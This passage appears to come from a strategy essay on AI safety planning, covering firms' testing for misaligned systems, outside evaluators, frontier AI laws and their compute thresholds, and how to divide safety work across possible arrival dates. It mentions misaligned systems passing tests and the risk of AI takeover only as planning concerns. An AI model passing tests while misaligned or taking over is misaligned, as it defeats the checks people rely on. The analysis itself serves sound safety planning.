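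A weaker test can remove the reason to stand aside. If misaligned systems pass 80 per cent of the time, a failed test leaves the first firm's chance at 5.3 per cent, still above its rival's 4 per cent. The two firms' failures may also be related. If the first firm's system failed because of a training method that both firms use, the result should also lower the estimate of the second firm's chance.

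Both firms should still wait if they can, because 4 per cent is a terrible chance. The example is more useful as a reason to make such an agreement in advance. Once a firm has built a system, its investors and staff will want to deploy it, and the second firm has a strong incentive to overstate its own chances. An outside tester trusted by both could compare their chances without revealing either firm's secrets to the other.

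Comparing AI systems becomes more valuable as more firms try to align one. If five firms each have an independent 10 per cent chance of aligning their system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. A merger gives up those separate attempts, unless the combined project keeps several teams working on different approaches. But the firms benefit from separate attempts only if they can tell which systems are aligned and can hold back the rest.

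### Outside evaluators and laws that cover several developers

In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators with access to both companies could see unreleased models and check how carefully each company trains them. They could also tell each company that its rival is being careful without revealing how far along the rival is. In the race models, this would build trust without giving close competitors a new reason to hurry. But the promises are voluntary and don't cover the other developers that might be first.

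Laws can bind developers that have made no voluntary safety commitments. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

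California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

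Computing thresholds miss some important models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 was trained with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it below California's threshold, but it labels that figure speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, probably used 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could build a transformative model without crossing either threshold. A large model that is briefly trained further is less likely to fall outside California's law, because the law also counts the computing power used in earlier training.

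Other gaps depend on who builds the model and where. The European Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company could therefore train a transformative model for its own use without being subject to most of these duties in the EU. California's law covers internal use, but its most extensive requirements do not apply to a new company with little revenue. It also does not require developers to get permission before training, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a large developer.

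## Planning for early and late arrival

No one knows which training run will first produce transformative AI, partly because no one knows when it will arrive. A run's arrival chance is the chance that transformative AI arrives during the period of the run, multiplied by the chance that this run produces it if it does arrive then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 15 per cent chance of arriving next year. If it does, a laboratory has a one-in-three chance of being first, divided equally among the five runs it has planned for that year. Each run then has an arrival chance of 1 per cent.

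Nobody can do this calculation for runs a decade away, because nobody has planned them and the company that carries them out may not exist yet. To cover distant dates, planners have to divide effort between periods instead of runs. The rule for dividing care among runs still helps, but effort aimed at a late arrival has years to grow, and many other people will have time to add to it.

### Which work to do first

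In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make work more valuable at some times than at others. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

One reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that a different kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

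Course setting means working out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. An earlier correction is worth more because more of the work that follows benefits from it. Self-improvement, such as training or improving how an organisation is run, also brings benefits for longer when done early.

Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord estimated that money in ordinary investments might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred extra hours of work. Recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

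Serial depth is the number of steps that people must complete one after another. Even a large crew of builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and a long chain of research may likewise need an early start. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He guessed that specialised research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended concentrating on growth, training and direction for about a decade, then shifting towards specialised research. He allowed for some early research that would show whether a risk was credible or help attract academics and donors.

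This advice depended on the forecasts of the time. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he was advising on ended in 2024, and many forecasters now expect such AI sooner, so by his reasoning specialised research should get a larger share.

Growing computing power gives a laboratory a similar reason to wait. In the scenario Gan uses, computing power doubles every six months, so a fixed 5 per cent share for safety research provides twice as much computing power after half a year. Gan also considers a laboratory that spends a year on safety research and then follows its original development path. Its total computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have used half of the total a year earlier now needs only an eighth. The laboratory can use the rest for more safety research or to serve customers.

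Waiting is risky because systems already in use stay dangerous while the laboratory prepares, and a late pause cannot undo risks the laboratory has already taken. A year's delay may also be too short. In Gan's scenario, the danger must be halved nearly six times to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling. This takes at least 17 months, even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research. The laboratory has 30 months in total, including 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory cannot both stay below the ceiling and meet the deadline.

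### Comparing early and late scenarios

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked whether a little extra safety work would do more good if people aimed it at early or at late arrival. S stands for the safety problem if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L for the problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years away. For each problem X:

- p(X) is the probability that people will face it.
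- r(X) is the total effort that everyone will have put into it by the time they need a solution.
- n(X) is the relevance of work done today, which is lower if nearsightedness leads people to work on the wrong things.

Because he thought nobody knew even roughly how hard either problem was, Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns. One more unit of effort then adds a chance of success proportional to 1/r(X), and its expected value is proportional to

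v(X) = p(X) × n(X) / r(X),

and dividing the value for early arrival by the value for late arrival gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The last ratio has the late problem on top because effort does less good where there is already more of it. The median inputs were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources, and

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but extra work to prepare for it was worth about three times as much, mainly because preparations for late arrival would receive ten times the effort.

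This supports moving only some of the work to early scenarios. On these inputs, a planner who controlled all present and future effort would raise the early problem's share from 9 to 25 per cent and then stop, with the late problem still getting about three times as much.

The calculation assumes that work done today does not affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes the opposite, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. Adding 1 per cent to the total today then leaves every later total 1 per cent higher. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whenever AI arrives. A unit of work is therefore worth more on the problem that has received less work so far, because it adds a larger percentage. If h(X) is the work done on X to date,

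v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Work for late arrival is now worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The inputs were guesses by a few of his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and their answers ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. Five people guessed each of the other ratios without discussion, and their answers for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and combining the highest gives 153.

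The table keeps the other median inputs and changes only the chance that arrival is early, given that it happens within the 70 years.

| Chance that arrival is early | Value of early work relative to late work, direct effect | The same, growth model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 18% (the 2015 median) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 3 |
| 75% | 45 | 9 |

Both models favour early work if the probability of early arrival is above 25 per cent. But the other inputs would probably change too. If people came to think early arrival was as likely as late arrival, more of them would work on the early problem. If the late problem then received twice as much effort as the early one, instead of ten times as much, the direct ratio would be 3 rather than 15. A planner today would also have to redraw the periods, because Cotton-Barratt's first 20 years end in 2035.

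The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If the value of extra effort fell only with the square root of total effort, the median inputs would give 1.04, almost a tie. If it fell with the square of total effort, they would give 33. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, published the abstract of a project that planned to estimate such inputs more carefully. The project would test nearsightedness, for example, by checking how well people in the past had predicted which precautions would help with future problems.

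Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally neglect early scenarios. People prefer concrete, nearby problems, which would draw them towards early arrival. But he thought the fear of looking foolish might be stronger, because someone who prepares for an unlikely early arrival will usually seem to have wasted their time.

### How wide the forecasts are

Forecasts have moved earlier since 2015, but they still span decades. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should spread their probability over many years rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are unsure themselves.

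Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, is well known for expecting AI soon. His median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from three to a hundred years away.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the question about the same event could move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

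A single predicted date hides most of the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo's forecast gives it a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. On that forecast, a planner who prepared only for the likeliest term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong. Ord warns against choosing whichever credible date is most convenient, and against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, since by then there may be time only for crude emergency measures.

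### Whether early arrival gives more leverage

Ord agrees that governments, academics and civil society should prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety do enough of this, and may even be betting on early arrival instead of insuring against it.

If transformative AI comes in 2035, the leading companies, their technology and the politics around them may be different. Work tailored to today's laboratories would lose value, while slower projects, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation, could have time to succeed. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so a new book, which takes about five years to have much effect, would keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. He had once thought it was too late for him to write another.

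The blog Multiplier reaches a different conclusion using the example of someone who can either start work in AI policy in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. The calculation uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will occur. He puts 15 per cent of their importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later.

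Starting work immediately covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance by the end of 2036. Taking the degree is slightly better, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. Multiplier then adjusts for leverage, the amount of good a given effort can do in each period. It triples the weight on the years before 2029 and divides the weight on the years after 2036 by three, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is currently easier to see which companies and methods matter. After rescaling, the weights are 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. With these weights, starting immediately scores about 87 and the degree about 61.

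The conclusion depends almost entirely on the multiplier, which is the value of effort before 2029 relative to effort in the following eight years. Immediate work is better if the multiplier is above 1.2. *Multiplier* uses a factor of three, taken from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and acknowledges that this figure may be completely wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates two kinds of benefit. Safety work may reduce the chance that AI takes over, or it may improve the future if AI does not take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The value of reducing takeover risk is

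(reduction in the chance of takeover) × (value of the future without a takeover),

and the value of improving the future is

(improvement in the future without a takeover) × (chance of avoiding a takeover).

Forethought compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, fewer people will have worked on takeover risk and the risk is probably higher, so one capable researcher may reduce it by more. But two of Forethought's researchers estimate that a future without takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came by 2035 rather than 2027, because society would be better prepared and AI would probably improve more slowly once it could do its own research. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore be worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

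Forethought's advice differs by role. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early arrival. Funders should plan for arrival closer to 2035, because new organisations cannot usefully spend tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. People working to improve futures in which AI does not take over should tentatively plan for later arrival, since takeover seems less likely if society has longer to prepare.

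The numbers behind this advice are weak. The two researchers' estimates for the same 2027 scenario differ nearly fivefold, although they roughly agree on the ratio between 2027 and 2035. The researchers say the order could easily have been reversed if they had made the estimates on another day. Their low estimate for 2045 depends heavily on China gaining influence, and one reader objected that they had hardly explained why the United States would lose its lead.

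The choice between spending now and investing in growth also depends on how fast resources grow. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, at 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, resources multiply by between 1.6 and 3.1 over five years. If the arrival of transformative AI within those five years would make the investment worthless, investing beats spending immediately only if the chance of that is below 38 per cent at the lower growth rate, or 67 per cent at the higher one. This calculation assumes that a given amount of effort does as much good in five years as it does now.

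People disagree partly about how useful work done for one scenario would be in the other. One reader of Ord's essay, who favours focusing on early arrival, expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if transformative AI comes later, but expects work aimed at later dates to help less if it comes early. This is plausible for tested audits and trained staff. Another reader replied that companies use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing ahead with more capable models, which could do harm whenever transformative AI arrives.

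### One budget or many

Someone who controls the entire AI safety budget can list the periods when transformative AI might arrive, estimate the probability of arrival and the returns to effort in each, and look for the best division. With logarithmic returns and equal relevance, a 25 per cent chance of early arrival means early work should get 25 per cent of the money.

In a fuller model, the budget earns interest and the funder chooses how much to spend each year. Researchers solved a model of this kind in 2022 for a single imaginary funder. They found that in most scenarios the funder should spend between 5 and 35 per cent of its capital a year, which was more than they thought the field was spending. An economist who reviewed the work found serious errors. For example, the value of spending after a warning depended on the units used for money. The percentages are therefore unreliable,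 though the method could still be useful.

A funder with only part of the budget has to predict what others will do. Suppose that two funders have $50 million each and agree that the chance of early arrival is 25 per cent. Together they should spend $25 million on early work. If each expects the other to ignore early arrival, each spends $25 million on it, twice as much as they should in total. If each expects the other to cover it, neither spends anything on it. This is a game, because each funder's best choice depends on the other's. In this case, the funders could solve the problem by publishing their plans.

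The game is harder if the funders disagree. Suppose one puts the chance of early arrival at 40 per cent and the other at 10. The first wants early work to receive $40 million in total, and the second wants it to receive $10 million. If the first spends $40 million on early work, the second will spend all its money on late work, and neither will then see any benefit in changing its own spending. The first funder gets exactly the total it wanted, because the second already spends nothing on early work and so cannot reduce the total further. If they had pooled their money and averaged their estimates, early work would have received $25 million.

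Laboratories and governments also respond. A company might cut its own testing when an outside group offers to do it, or a government might start to fund a field after private donors show that it produces results. Cotton-Barratt's growth model includes responses that add to the work but not those that reduce it. A small funder can often do best by finding out which periods and kinds of work larger funders neglect, then checking regularly whether that has changed.

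### A plan that can change

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. If an attack would be serious enough, planners prepare for it even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. For AI safety, this means keeping some capacity ready in case transformative AI arrives suddenly, while also funding work that matures later.

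Suppose a foundation pays for the work of 100 people. It could keep 20 of them as a reserve, doing ordinary projects that they can drop within a week. If they spent a tenth of their time practising for an emergency, the reserve would cost the equivalent of two full-time staff. Leaving all 20 idle would cost ten times as much, and they would probably be less skilled when an emergency came. The reserve would apply whatever tested methods could be used at short notice.

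Money alone won't prepare the foundation for early arrival, because it cannot hire experienced researchers within three months. It can arrange access to computing power, models and borrowed staff beforehand. It should also consider how it invests its money. Shares in leading AI companies may be worth most if AI arrives early, when there is little time to spend the proceeds. They may fall sharply if progress stalls, when long projects need support. A foundation that holds many such shares could sell some to fund those projects in advance.

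To value work that matures later, the foundation can multiply each project's benefit by the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before the project is ready. The table uses invented benefits and three forecasts. In the middle forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived is 90 per cent after one year, 60 per cent after five and 40 per cent after ten. These chances are 75, 30 and 10 per cent in the early forecast, and 97, 85 and 70 per cent in the late forecast.

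| Project | Ready after | Benefit if ready in time | Expected benefit, early forecast | Middle forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an audit tool | 1 year | 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 9.7 |
| Train new researchers | 5 years | 20 | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| Found a research field | 10 years | 30 | 3 | 12 | 21 |

The audit tool is the best project under the early forecast and the worst under the late one, but its expected benefit varies least between the two. Since each project has diminishing returns, the foundation would normally fund all three and adjust their shares as its forecast changes.

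The foundation needs fixed dates for reviewing its plan. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities could emerge in the late 2020s. A review every three months would give the foundation several chances a year to change course without responding to every new forecast. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues that a plan is too fragile if small changes in a forecast upset it. Large changes still matter. If the chance of arrival within 20 years rises from 40 to 90 per cent, the chance that a project needing 20 years will be ready in time falls from 60 to 10 per cent, and the project's expected value falls to a sixth.

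The foundation should also decide in advance which signs will prompt an immediate review. Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that planners should revise the assumptions behind later dates: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The table adds other signs and possible responses.

| Sign | Possible response |
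|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks without help | Move some staff from ten-year projects to tools that will be ready within a year |
| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Call on the reserve and stop starting long projects |
| Scores on private tests rise far above their trend | Hold a review immediately and look for the cause |
| Progress stalls for two years, or investment in AI collapses | Expand training and basic research |
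| A company or country outside the plan takes the lead | Move effort away from work tied to the former leaders |

Some of these signs are hard to observe. METR's tests become unreliable long before task lengths reach several weeks, so planners would need harder tests to recognise the first sign. Laboratories are best placed to know how much of their own research AI does, but competition gives them reasons to keep this private. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories should agree on common measures, through voluntary commitments or arrangements with government.

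A sign should shift the mix according to how much more likely it is if arrival is early than if it is late. Suppose the foundation puts the chance of early arrival at 25 per cent, or odds of one to three, and then sees a result that is three times as likely if arrival is early. The odds become even, and with logarithmic returns and equal relevance, early work should rise from a quarter of all effort to half. A result only 1.2 times as likely would raise the chance to 29 per cent, which hardly justifies reorganising the staff.

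Different decisions also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do and whether existing defences still work, and programmes for workers on actual changes in jobs and productivity. The foundation can move its reserve staff on fairly weak evidence, since they can return to their projects after a false alarm. It should have much stronger evidence before closing a training programme that took five years to build.
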